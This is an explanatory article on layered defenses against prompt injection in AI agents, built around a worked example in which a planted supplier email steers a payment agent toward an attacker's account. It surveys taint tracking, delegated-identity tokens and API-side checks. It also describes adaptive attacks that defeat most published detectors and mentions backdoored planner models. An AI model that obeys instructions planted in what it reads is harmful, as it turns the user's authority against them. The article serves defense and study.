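# Defense in depth for prompt injection: how taint, identity and API controls combine

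## How an injected instruction becomes an action, and where it can be stopped

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes text that a large language model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the person the software serves. The attack matters most for AI agents, which let a model read outside material and also act, for instance by sending mail or moving money. Defense in depth places separate checks between the attacker's text and the harmful action: controls on untrusted text, controls on the agent's identity and delegated authority, and a control at the API (the interface through which one program requests an action from another) that carries the action out.

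*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that takes in material from its surroundings, keeps state over many turns, plans a series of steps, and invokes tools to change something outside itself. A tool is an ordinary function that the developer describes to the model. To propose a call, the model writes text that names the function and fills in its arguments. A surrounding program, the runtime, then parses that text, runs the function, and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

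An injected instruction reaches the model when a tool result is pasted into its input. In principle, an agent should give the most weight to its developer, then to the operator who deploys it, then to the user, and the least to whatever it finds in its environment. But Chu observes that tool results usually arrive without any mark of how far to trust them.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the system, only a web page the agent will retrieve or an email address to write to. Greshake, Endres and colleagues named the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4, and showed that the planted text could control whether and how an application called other APIs.

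### Why the model cannot be relied on to tell instructions from data

Databases solve a similar problem with parameterised queries, which have a fixed command and slots for values. The database engine never runs what a visitor types into a slot as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that developers can't simply copy this fix because a language model has no such slots. The developer's rules, the user's request and the text of an email all become one sequence of tokens (word fragments), from which the model predicts the next token.

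Developers use role tags to label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to treat tool text as information, not orders. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models' internal activations reflect these tags. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers on the activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style didn't match its tag. On one model, text that was written like a user's message but tagged as tool output still scored 88% as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but an informative one, because the confusion was measured before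 the model produced any output.

A model can follow instructions in its data even when no one is attacking it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model in a simulated email client that was told to summarize messages and not to follow any instructions in them. When a message about a team-building event asked for a reply confirming attendance, the model called the API and sent one.

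Zverev and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the problem. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a short extra request $x$ (the probe), and compare the model's output when the probe sits among the data with its output when the probe sits among the instructions:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the model and $D$ measures how much two output distributions differ. A model that ignores the boundary scores zero. To estimate the score in practice, they used probes with one-word answers. For example, a model asked to judge the sentiment of a product review should not print "murder" when the review also asks what a group of crows is called. When a model answered a probe placed in its instructions, they checked whether it left the same probe unanswered in the data. The nine models from 2023 and 2024 did so between 13% and 73% of the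 time. Fine-tuning raised the average for the seven open models to about 95%, but the share of probes they executed when they were supposed to fell from 68% to 50%.

Those models are now old, and training has improved. *LLMON* (2026) proposes a markup language that explicitly separates instructions from data. Models fine-tuned on this markup picked the right instruction among several competing ones in more than 83% of cases. That is still far from reliable enough for a payment system.

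Could better training close the gap entirely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot. Their argument starts from a standard result in statistics. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

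$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text produce representations that never overlap and 0 if they produce identical ones. Any overlap leaves some error. For raw token embeddings the overlap is certain, because instructions and emails share words like "the" and "send". For the later internal states, which actually drive the model's decisions, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and defend the assumption as plausible. The error could also be very small. I would therefore read the preprint as a case against guarantees, and not as evidence that training is useless.

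The theorem does not cover designs in which a policy engine outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead. David C reaches a similar conclusion from practice, recommending deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do rather than relying on keeping bad text away from the model.

### An invoice, followed from email to payment

Suppose a company runs an accounts-payable agent. It reads supplier email and can call a tool named `pay_invoice`, which takes a payee and an amount. An employee tells it to pay this week's invoices. The inbox contains the real invoices and an email in which an attacker tells the agent to pay 4,800 dollars to the attacker's account.

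The runtime fetches the email and places it in the model's input beside the employee's request. If the injection works, the model proposes `pay_invoice` with the attacker's account as payee. The runtime attaches an access token, a credential that carries the employee's delegated authority to the service. The payment API receives the call and the token, and moves the money. Every step is technically valid, so an agent without further checks would complete the payment. The company can block it at three points.

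| Where the request is | Layer | Rule in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Email text becomes an argument of the proposed call | Injection layer | The payee may not come from email; the amount may |
| The call needs a token | Identity layer | The token permits only invoice payments, for one user and one task |
| The call reaches the payment API | Target-API layer | The API pays only verified suppliers, up to 5,000 dollars |

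At the first point, software that labels each value with its source finds that the payee came from an email and blocks the call. It may allow an amount that came from an invoice, because the agent needs those amounts to do its job.

Whether the token stops the planted call depends on what the employee asked for. If she had asked only for a summary of her inbox, the agent would have no token for payments and the call would fail. But she asked for payments, and a transfer to the attacker formally counts as an invoice payment. Unless the company ties the task to particular invoices, the token stops only variants of the attack, such as a payment on a colleague's behalf or a call that adds a new supplier to the verified list.

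The API then refuses the payment because the payee is not among the verified suppliers. The ceiling would not have stopped this payment, because 4,800 dollars is below it. Defenders treat the three refusals together as the security property, since the attacker has to get past every one. A verified supplier could still pad a 3,000-dollar invoice to 4,800 without breaking any of the rules.

### The confused deputy and the checks that answer it

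Security engineers knew this pattern long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

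A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for a person who lacks that authority. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having both its own permission and the user's, with no way to indicate which one a given write relied on. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable handle that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no handle to pass to the compiler. The accounts-payable agent has the same problem when a badly designed runtime lets it use the company's authority to pay an account named by an attacker.

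Tymshare could repair its compiler, but David C concludes that designers can only reduce the risk in a language model, not remove it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it draws no inherent distinction between data and instructions. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between two developers, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is good where a company can follow it, but the accounts-payable agent can't, because it must read strangers' email and pay bills in the same task. It therefore needs finer rules about which sources each value may come from.

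Those rules need something to enforce them. A reference monitor is a mechanism that controls programs' access to resources and meets three conditions: every request passes through it, no unauthorized party can alter it, and people can inspect it well enough to judge whether it works. The idea came out of work in the early 1970s for the US Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, including *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). A language model is poorly suited to the role because the attacker's text goes straight into its input and nobody can read its weights to confirm what it will refuse. A check against a list of verified suppliers and a comparison with a 5,000-dollar threshold are much better suited.

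*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives two principles for using such a mechanism. Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. For the agent, this means checking the actual payee and amount of each `pay_invoice` call, because a single check at the start of the session would miss the planted one. Least privilege requires that a program run with only the permissions its job needs, so the agent gets a token that only allows invoice payments.

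"Defense in depth" is a military term for successive defensive positions, arranged so that losing one does not lose everything. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege is closely related; it holds that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. Pant and colleagues point to buffer overflows as a precedent. In that attack, data written into memory ends up running as code, and containing it took roughly three decades of partial measures: markers that reveal a corrupted stack, randomized memory layouts, and memory regions that hardware will not execute. The precedent supports layering, but memory-safe programming languages eventually eliminated the underlying class of bug, and language models have no equivalent so far.

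### What the attacker can do

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), a preprint on payment agents and similar tools, describes the usual threat model as an adversary who "controls content, not code". The attacker can write emails, web pages, support tickets or anything else the agent may read, but cannot change the runtime, the tools or the policy, and does not hold the keys that sign tokens. In the example, a planted email can change the payee in the proposed call but not the list of verified suppliers. The model excludes stolen credentials and a dishonest employee who edits that list, though these are serious problems too.

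Within these limits, attackers vary widely in strength, so a defense that looks excellent against a weak attacker may do little against a strong one.

The one-shot attacker sends a single prepared email and learns nothing from its failure. A fixed collection of test attacks represents this attacker.

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and revises the attack after each failure, perhaps by sending a new email each day and checking whether money has arrived. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers and adaptive methods reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. Mellafe Zuvic automated this kind of attack by passing the payment gate's reasons for each refusal back to an attacking model over 40 rounds. But David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, and that failed tool calls in the logs can expose them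 early.

The compromised model is a worst-case assumption that the model proposes whatever call the attacker wants. The cause may be a clever email or a backdoor planted in the model's weights during training. Mellafe Zuvic treats the two alike, because both arrive at the payment gate as a proposed call, and runs one test with a fixed malicious output in place of a live model. The assumption is pessimistic, since many planted emails fail at the model and never produce a call. It also leaves out harm that needs no tool, such as a false summary that persuades the employee to make the payment herself. Its advantage is that nobody has to estimate how well a particular model resists a particular wording. Under this assumption, training the model to ignore planted instructions gives no protection, so the surrounding software must refuse the call to protect the company's money.

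## Marking and tracking untrusted content

Some controls in the injection layer make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction. Developers mark the untrusted text, train the model to ignore instructions inside it, or scan it with a detector before the model reads it. These controls are probabilistic, so an attacker who keeps trying may find wording that works. Taint tracking is deterministic. It labels each value with its source, as in the invoice example, so a rule that blocks payments to payees taken from email applies however persuasive the email is.

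### Lowering the odds that the model obeys

Marking untrusted text takes the least work. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special delimiters and tells the model how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model is no longer following it. For the accounts-payable agent, the runtime would put delimiters around every email and repeat "pay this week's invoices" at the end. But the model still reads the attacker's email and can propose the attacker's payment.

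A detector is a separate classifier that gives each incoming text a risk score, and the software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared detectors built on word patterns, on meaning, on structural signs such as text posing as a system prompt, and on transformer encoders (neural networks that read each word in the context of the others). The encoders did best overall, but the best detector varied between test sets, and a simple word-based detector stayed competitive on a set of hard cases. A company therefore can't tell from a single benchmark which detector will suit its mail.

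The company also has to choose the threshold. Suppose it receives 10,000 harmless emails a month. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of them blocks 100, and some of those will be invoices. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless emails but lets more attacks through. Akinrele and Gowda want detectors judged under a strict limit on false alarms because a detector can score attacks higher than harmless text on average and still miss many attacks at a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably low.

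### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defenses. Ten target prompt injection, and two target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules.

Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposed candidate texts, scored them by the target's response, and revised the most promising. One version used the model's internal gradients to choose the changes, and another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. A third had a language model rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the 12 defenses. The adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of them.

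Many of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office applications. It plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agents read. The attack columns below show the share of scenarios where the agent carried out the attacker's task. PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs.

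| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
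| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON appeared perfect against the fixed attack on Gemini but failed against most of the adaptive ones. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the detectors, though with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks as it did without a defense. Training fared no better, as the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 fine-tuned to resist injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

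These rates overstate what an outsider could achieve by emailing the accounts-payable agent, because the search attack saw how the target responded to each attempt and, against detectors, also received the confidence score. The attack succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini than against Gemini, and spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini somewhat. The experiment still shows that a near-zero score on a fixed test isn't evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues also found that stacking several detectors didn't stop the attacks, which matters for defense in depth because two detectors reading the same text can share a weakness. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

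Persistence helps attackers as much as skill does. In the human contest, under 1% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, yet contestants eventually beat every challenge. Against Gemini with spotlighting, the automated search typically needed 14 queries to succeed. According to secondhand reports, the system card (safety document) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model Anthropic has since replaced, shows a similar gap in computer use, with 8% success for a single attempt and 50% for repeated attempts. A low success rate per attempt therefore protects a company only if something else limits the number of attempts.

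Nasr and colleagues left out defenses in which the agent fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. The attack would have been certain to fail against these defenses in most of their scenarios, because the attacker's text arrives too late to change the plan. They add that such defenses suit only a limited set of tasks. Both points also apply to taint tracking.

### Following the payee and the amount

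Taint tracking comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. It starts at the sources, the places where data enters the system. The accounts-payable agent's sources include the employee's request, the list of verified suppliers and the inbox. The runtime labels data from the request and the supplier list as trusted (T) and data from the inbox as untrusted (U).

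When software computes a new value from old ones, the result carries the labels of all its inputs. If $z$ comes from $x$ and $y$, then

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

where $\ell$ stands for a label and $\sqcup$, the join, picks the more restrictive one. Joining T with U gives U, so one untrusted ingredient taints the whole result. Adding a shipping fee from an email to a price from the company's contract produces an untrusted total.

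Labels can also protect secrets. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels each document with the set of people who may read it. When two documents are combined, the join of their labels keeps only the people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one file and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of the two. This guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, an agent that asks suppliers for more time to pay whenever cash is short reveals something about the company's finances, even if its messages contain no figures.

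Labels have an effect only at a sink, a place where a value does something that matters. Here the sink is `pay_invoice`. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the check as a comparison between the labels on a call and the limits in a policy. A call to tool $f$ may go ahead if

$$\ell_f \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \ \text{ for every argument } i$$

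Here $\ell_f$ is the label on the decision to call the tool, $\ell_i$ is the label on argument $i$, and each $\pi$ is the most restrictive label the policy accepts in that position. The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "no more restrictive than", so T passes everywhere and U passes only where the policy accepts U.

In this notation, the company's rule for `pay_invoice` accepts only T for the decision and the payee, but accepts U for the amount. The planted call fails on the payee alone, because the attacker's account number came from an email.

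Genuine suppliers also send their account numbers by email. A strict rule would block every payment, so the company needs endorsement, a deliberate decision to let a tainted value be used for a stated purpose. Suppose the runtime takes a supplier's name from the invoice and looks up the account number in the verified list. Under the join rule the account number is still tainted, because text from an email determined which entry the software picked. But the attacker can no longer supply their own account. If the list has 64 suppliers, the attacker can at most choose among them, which is six bits of influence over the payee, and the company may reasonably endorse the result.

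FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues designed at Microsoft, can label each value with its type as well as its trust level. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email while barring free text, since an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit. But the answer can still be false. If the agent asks whether an invoice is due and a dishonest supplier's email produces a false "yes", the agent pays the supplier early.

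### When the taint reaches every call

In ordinary software, a programmer can see which variables affect which others, but a language model mixes its whole input, so any earlier email might have influenced any later word. If the runtime applies the join rule cautiously, the first email taints everything the model writes afterwards, including the decision to call `pay_invoice`. The runtime then blocks even the payments the employee asked for. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen et al., 2025) describes this as an especially severe case of label creep, a long-standing problem in information-flow control.

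Costa and colleagues tested how FIDES affects task completion on AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and no attacks. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into the model's input. The table shows the percentage of user tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
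| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped all 152 injections that had succeeded against the basic agent without them, by the researchers' own count after they corrected the benchmark's scoring. But in banking, the checks also prevented the basic agent from completing more than half of the legitimate tasks it could do before. Travel tasks avoided this loss because their policies let many tools run in a tainted context as long as no confidential data leaks.

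### Keeping the labels meaningful

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern. A planning model sees the employee's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model with no tools extracts values from the emails. The program stores these values in variables, which the planner refers to by name without seeing their contents. Because ordinary code moves the values around, the runtime can track each value's label exactly.

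For the invoice task, the planner might write a program that extracts the supplier and amount from each invoice, looks up the supplier's account, and calls `pay_invoice`. The attacker's email can corrupt an extracted value, but it can't add a step to the program. Because the plan can't depend on what the emails contain, this design doesn't work for a request like "do whatever the attached checklist asks", which requires the agent to read the checklist before it plans.

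CaMeL is usually reported to complete 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss depends heavily on the task and the design, and Kolluri and colleagues put it at up to 30% for deterministic defenses.

FIDES gives the planner more freedom by hiding data in a variable only when showing it would raise the label on the planner's context. The planner can query the quarantined model about a variable or read the contents itself. Reading them taints the context from then on, so the runtime restricts later calls. With checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that handled the variables better. Many of its remaining failures were by design. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behavior that injection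 attacks depend on.

Two features of this evaluation make the result look better than it should. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company labeling its own data doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. The researchers also excluded attacks that only falsify text. A planted email can make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary, and under the default policy FIDES will deliver it. The accounts-payable agent could therefore tell the employee that an invoice is overdue when it isn't, even if every tool call obeyed the rules.

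RTBAS keeps a single model but controls which passages are in its context at each step. Before the model proposes a tool call, a screener selects the earlier passages that are relevant. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each passage affects the output. The runtime joins the labels of the relevant passages and hides every passage whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. If the joined label violates the policy for the proposed call, the runtime asks the user to confirm the call.

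This order makes the screener's mistakes fairly safe. Suppose the employee asks for a calendar entry and the screener overlooks a malicious email. The relevant passages are all trusted, so the runtime hides the email and it can't influence the call. If the screener wrongly counts the email as relevant, the call carries an untrusted label and the employee is asked for an unnecessary confirmation. Invoice payments are harder to protect because the genuine invoices are both relevant and untrusted, so the runtime leaves other untrusted emails visible, including the attacker's. RTBAS would then ask the employee to confirm the payment, and the protection depends on her noticing the wrong account.

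On AgentDojo, Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Task completion without an attack fell by 10% with the language-model screener and by 7.4% with the attention-based one. These figures don't include any help from users, because the test skipped suspicious calls. In the Slack tasks, which often involve acting on web content, completion dropped to 22% and 33%. The language-model screener also more than doubled the tokens and time needed for a banking task. One attack in the office suite succeeded because the researchers had wrongly labeled the text containing it as the user's own, so the policy allowed it.

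Another way to limit the spread is to reconstruct the dependencies as the agent works. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns the agent's record of prompts, tool calls and results into a graph that links each argument to the text it seems to depend on, and checks the labels along those links. It reports an attack success rate of 3% on AgentDojo and a loss of about 1% in completed tasks. But part of the graph is inferred, so if the analyzer misses a link between an email and a payee, the taint presumably disappears at that point. RTBAS avoids this particular error by removing the passages it regards as irrelevant.

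### What the person has to approve

Most of these systems ask a person to decide when a rule blocks a useful action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this makes the usual comparison unfair to deterministic defenses. Researchers usually score the defended agent on what it completes without human help, and compare it with an undefended agent whose actions nobody checks. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve many of an agent's actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how many tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ human interventions, and how many interventions it needs in total.

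The Prudentia agent adds planning to FIDES. It tells the model which labels and policies apply, so that the model can avoid tainting its context needlessly. It also lets the model ask the user to endorse data before reading it. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each of which needs a sensitive tool call. If the user endorses the email before the agent reads it, the agent can complete all ten tasks after one question, instead of asking her to approve each call.

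On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when neither could ask for help, and it reduced total interventions by up to a factor of 1.9. It needed no interventions on WASP, a benchmark in which the right sequence of calls never depends on the data.

Fewer questions should make people less likely to click "yes" by habit. But endorsing an email is a bigger decision than approving a call. An employee who approves a payment sees the account it will go to. If she endorses an email and overlooks an attacker's instruction in it, the instruction enters the planner's context as trusted and can steer every later call. The experiment doesn't measure this risk, because it counted interventions on harmless tasks, on the assumption that the user would approve each one. Kolluri and colleagues were more cautious about confidential data. They did not let users release it wholesale, because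 whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on where the data is going.

CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia also assume that the planning model itself can be trusted. They protect it from planted text, but not from a backdoor in its weights. If a backdoored planner wrote the attacker's account number into its program unprompted, the runtime would allow it because the value came from a trusted context. Taint tracking therefore protects against the compromised model described in the previous section only when the compromise arrives through labeled data.

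### Giving each source its own share of authority

More recent work also treats the planner as untrusted. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who selects two PDFs and asks an agent to extract their tables and file an issue in a named code repository. Hidden text in one PDF names a different repository. A list of permitted tools won't stop the agent from filing the issue there, because filing issues is allowed. The company needs a rule that a PDF may never determine the repository, however ordinary the repository looks.

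The IntentCap system distinguishes four sources of context: the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool descriptions, and what the agent encounters while running. Each field of a proposed action belongs to exactly one source. The user's request supplies destinations and approvals, workflow instructions supply the permitted steps, tool descriptions supply the form of the call, and files and tool results supply only observed values. This is finer than dividing content into trusted and untrusted, because even an accurate tool description should not determine where money is sent.

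A language model turns these pieces into a lease, a short-lived permission for one operation with particular arguments. A deterministic checker outside the model then compares the lease with its sources. For the repository field, it looks for the repository's name in the user's request. The attacker's repository isn't there, so the checker refuses the call. A lease can only narrow what the user authorized, and it expires after use. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, that agent receives even less authority.

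In the accounts-payable case, an employee who says "pay this week's invoices" names no payees, so the checker has nothing to match. She would have to select the invoices or authorize the verified supplier list as the place to look up accounts. That takes more effort than a one-line request, but it gives the software a record of what she approved.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted none of the unsafe ones. To test whether the four-way division matters, they merged all the sources into one general trusted context. The checker then accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). These results cover decisions about proposed actions in recorded or constructed cases. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet tested adaptive attacks on the labeling or the leases, or measured how often attacks succeed from start to finish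 and how much delay the checks add.

Even a correct lease lets outsiders influence some fields, because the task requires it. For example, the PDFs may influence the text of the issue, and a supplier's invoice determines the amount the agent pays.

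## Agent identity and delegated authority

Taint labels describe where the data in a call came from, while the identity layer shows which software is calling, for which user, for what task, and through which chain of agents. In the invoice example, the payment API should be able to verify that the accounts-payable agent is calling for a particular employee, who asked it to pay this week's invoices.

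Authentication establishes who is calling, and a separate authorization check decides what that caller may do. An injection doesn't interfere with authentication, because the accounts-payable agent is still the same program with the same credentials after it reads the attacker's email.

Most designs build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a person give an application limited access to a service without handing over a password. The person approves a scope, the set of operations the application may perform. An authorization server then issues an access token, which the application attaches to each request. Goswami (2025) argues in *Agentic JWT* that this arrangement assumes the application will do what the user wants. That is reasonable for a program whose developer fixed every step in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs, and an email it reads can influence the choice.

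### Acting for a user without impersonating her

The easiest way to connect an agent to a payment API is to give it the employee's own token. This is called impersonation, and it means the API attributes every payment to the employee and cannot distinguish the ones the agent made. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, argues that both impersonation and the usual alternative, a static API key with broad permissions, destroy the accountability that made OAuth valuable.

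Under delegation, the token names both the employee and the agent, so the API can identify requests the agent makes on the employee's behalf. The company can then set different rules for each, such as letting the employee pay up to 50,000 dollars herself but limiting the agent to 5,000. After a fraud, investigators can also see from the logs which payments the agent made.

### One payment, followed through its tokens

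Suppose the employee asks the agent to pay this week's invoices. The runtime gets a token for the payment API in four steps.

1. The company's platform gives the agent a workload identity, a cryptographic credential that belongs to a running program instead of a person. SPIFFE is one standard for such credentials.
2. The employee logs in and approves the agent's access, which gives the runtime a token that represents her.
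3. The runtime sends both credentials to the authorization server and asks to exchange them for a token that works at the payment API. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out the procedure, which engineers usually cite as RFC 8693.
4. The server checks that this agent may act for this employee, then issues a new token with the employee as its subject and the agent as its actor.

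The new token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of named fields known as claims. A simplified version looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-api",
  "sub": "employee-117",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-payable-agent" },
  "scope": "invoice:pay",
  "task": "weekly-invoices",
  "exp": "14:05, five minutes after issue",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the agent's public key" }
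}
```

The `sub` claim identifies the employee, and the `act` claim identifies the agent. The `aud` claim restricts the token to the payment API, and the `scope` claim restricts it to invoice payments. The `task` claim is invented for this example, because token exchange has no standard field for the user's task. The authorization server signs the whole token, so the API can detect any change to it.

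The `cnf` claim binds the token to a key, so the runtime must sign each request with the agent's private key, for instance by using an OAuth extension called DPoP. If the API checks the signature, an attacker who copies the token from a log file can't use it from another computer, as they could with a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. But this doesn't stop an attacker who hijacks the agent, because the runtime will sign the planted call with the right key.

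For large payments, the company can ask the user for consent on a separate device. *AI Identity* describes a flow in which the authorization server's operator sends a prompt to the user's registered phone and issues the token only after she approves. The attacker's email can't be used to approve the request, but the user may approve it herself without paying attention, especially if the prompt asks about "an invoice payment" and doesn't show the account.

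*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the user sign the delegation herself. Her delegation token refers to separate tokens that identify her and the agent, and lists the privileges she granted and when they expire. This gives the payment API stronger evidence that she knowingly appointed the agent, but no evidence that she chose this payee.

### When one agent calls another

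The company might let an outside vendor's assistant take the employee's request and pass it to the company's own payment agent. *AIP* (2026) points out that the two dominant protocols for connecting agents don't establish each agent's identity in such a chain. The Model Context Protocol defines how agents communicate with tools, and Agent2Agent defines how they communicate with each other.

Token exchange can represent a delegation chain by nesting one actor inside another, but Goswami notes that the standard leaves enforcement to implementers. McGuinness (2026) adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types.

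*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension to transaction tokens for requests that travel through many services inside one company. These short-lived tokens accompany a single transaction from service to service. The extension adds a claim called `agentic_ctx`, which names the agent that started the chain and the agent making the current request, and counts the agents involved so far. The claim can also carry an assurance level, the company's rating of how far it trusts the agents in the chain.

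When a new agent takes over, it asks the token service for a replacement token. The user and the original actor stay the same, the scope can only shrink, and the count rises by one. The assurance level follows the weakest agent:

$$a_{\text{new}} = \min(a_{\text{old}},\, a_{\text{agent}})$$

If the company rates the vendor's assistant "low" and its own payment agent "high", the payment API still receives "low" and can refuse the call. This prevents what Raut calls identity laundering, in which an untrusted agent gains trust by passing its request through a trusted one. The protection depends on every agent requesting a replacement token. If one forwards the old token instead, the count and the assurance level no longer describe the real chain.

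Raut's most useful rule against injection is that only the surrounding software may request tokens. It must not offer token exchange to the model as a tool, and no credential may appear in the model's input or output. A planted email therefore can't make the agent print its token or request a broader one. Raut acknowledges that a token does not prove that the company followed this rule.

The token names only the first and current agents, so an investigator must consult the token service's log for the others. *SentinelAgent* (2026) links the whole chain cryptographically. Each delegation token $\tau_i$ contains a hash of the one before it,

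$$h_i = H(\tau_{i-1})$$

and the recipient of each token must be the sender of the next, starting from a human user. Anyone who alters an earlier token changes its hash and breaks the link. *HDP* (2026) also signs each step of a delegation, but only to record that a person authorized the task. It leaves enforcement to other software, so it would help the company investigate the attacker's payment but wouldn't block it.

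Raut's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Version 03 is dated October 2026 and expires on 4 May 2027. The draft's name marks it as an individual submission that no working group has adopted. Raut seeks informational status for it, so it would not become an internet standard even if published.

### No warning about untrusted content

None of Raut's fields would indicate to the payment API that an attacker's email influenced the request. The assurance level rates the agents regardless of what they have read, so a "high" agent keeps its rating after opening the attacker's email. Transaction tokens can also carry details of the transaction, such as the stock and quantity in one of Raut's examples. For an invoice, these could be the payee and the amount, but no field records where those values came from.

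Goswami's latest proposal, covered below, also lacks such a field. The closest match is the IETF draft *SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026), which specifies a log of what each agent produced and how filters changed it. The token carries a Merkle root, a single hash that commits to the entire log. An investigator could use it to prove which text an agent passed on and that nobody has altered the record. But an account number supplied by an attacker would pass the same check, because the hash doesn't verify that the recorded text is trustworthy.

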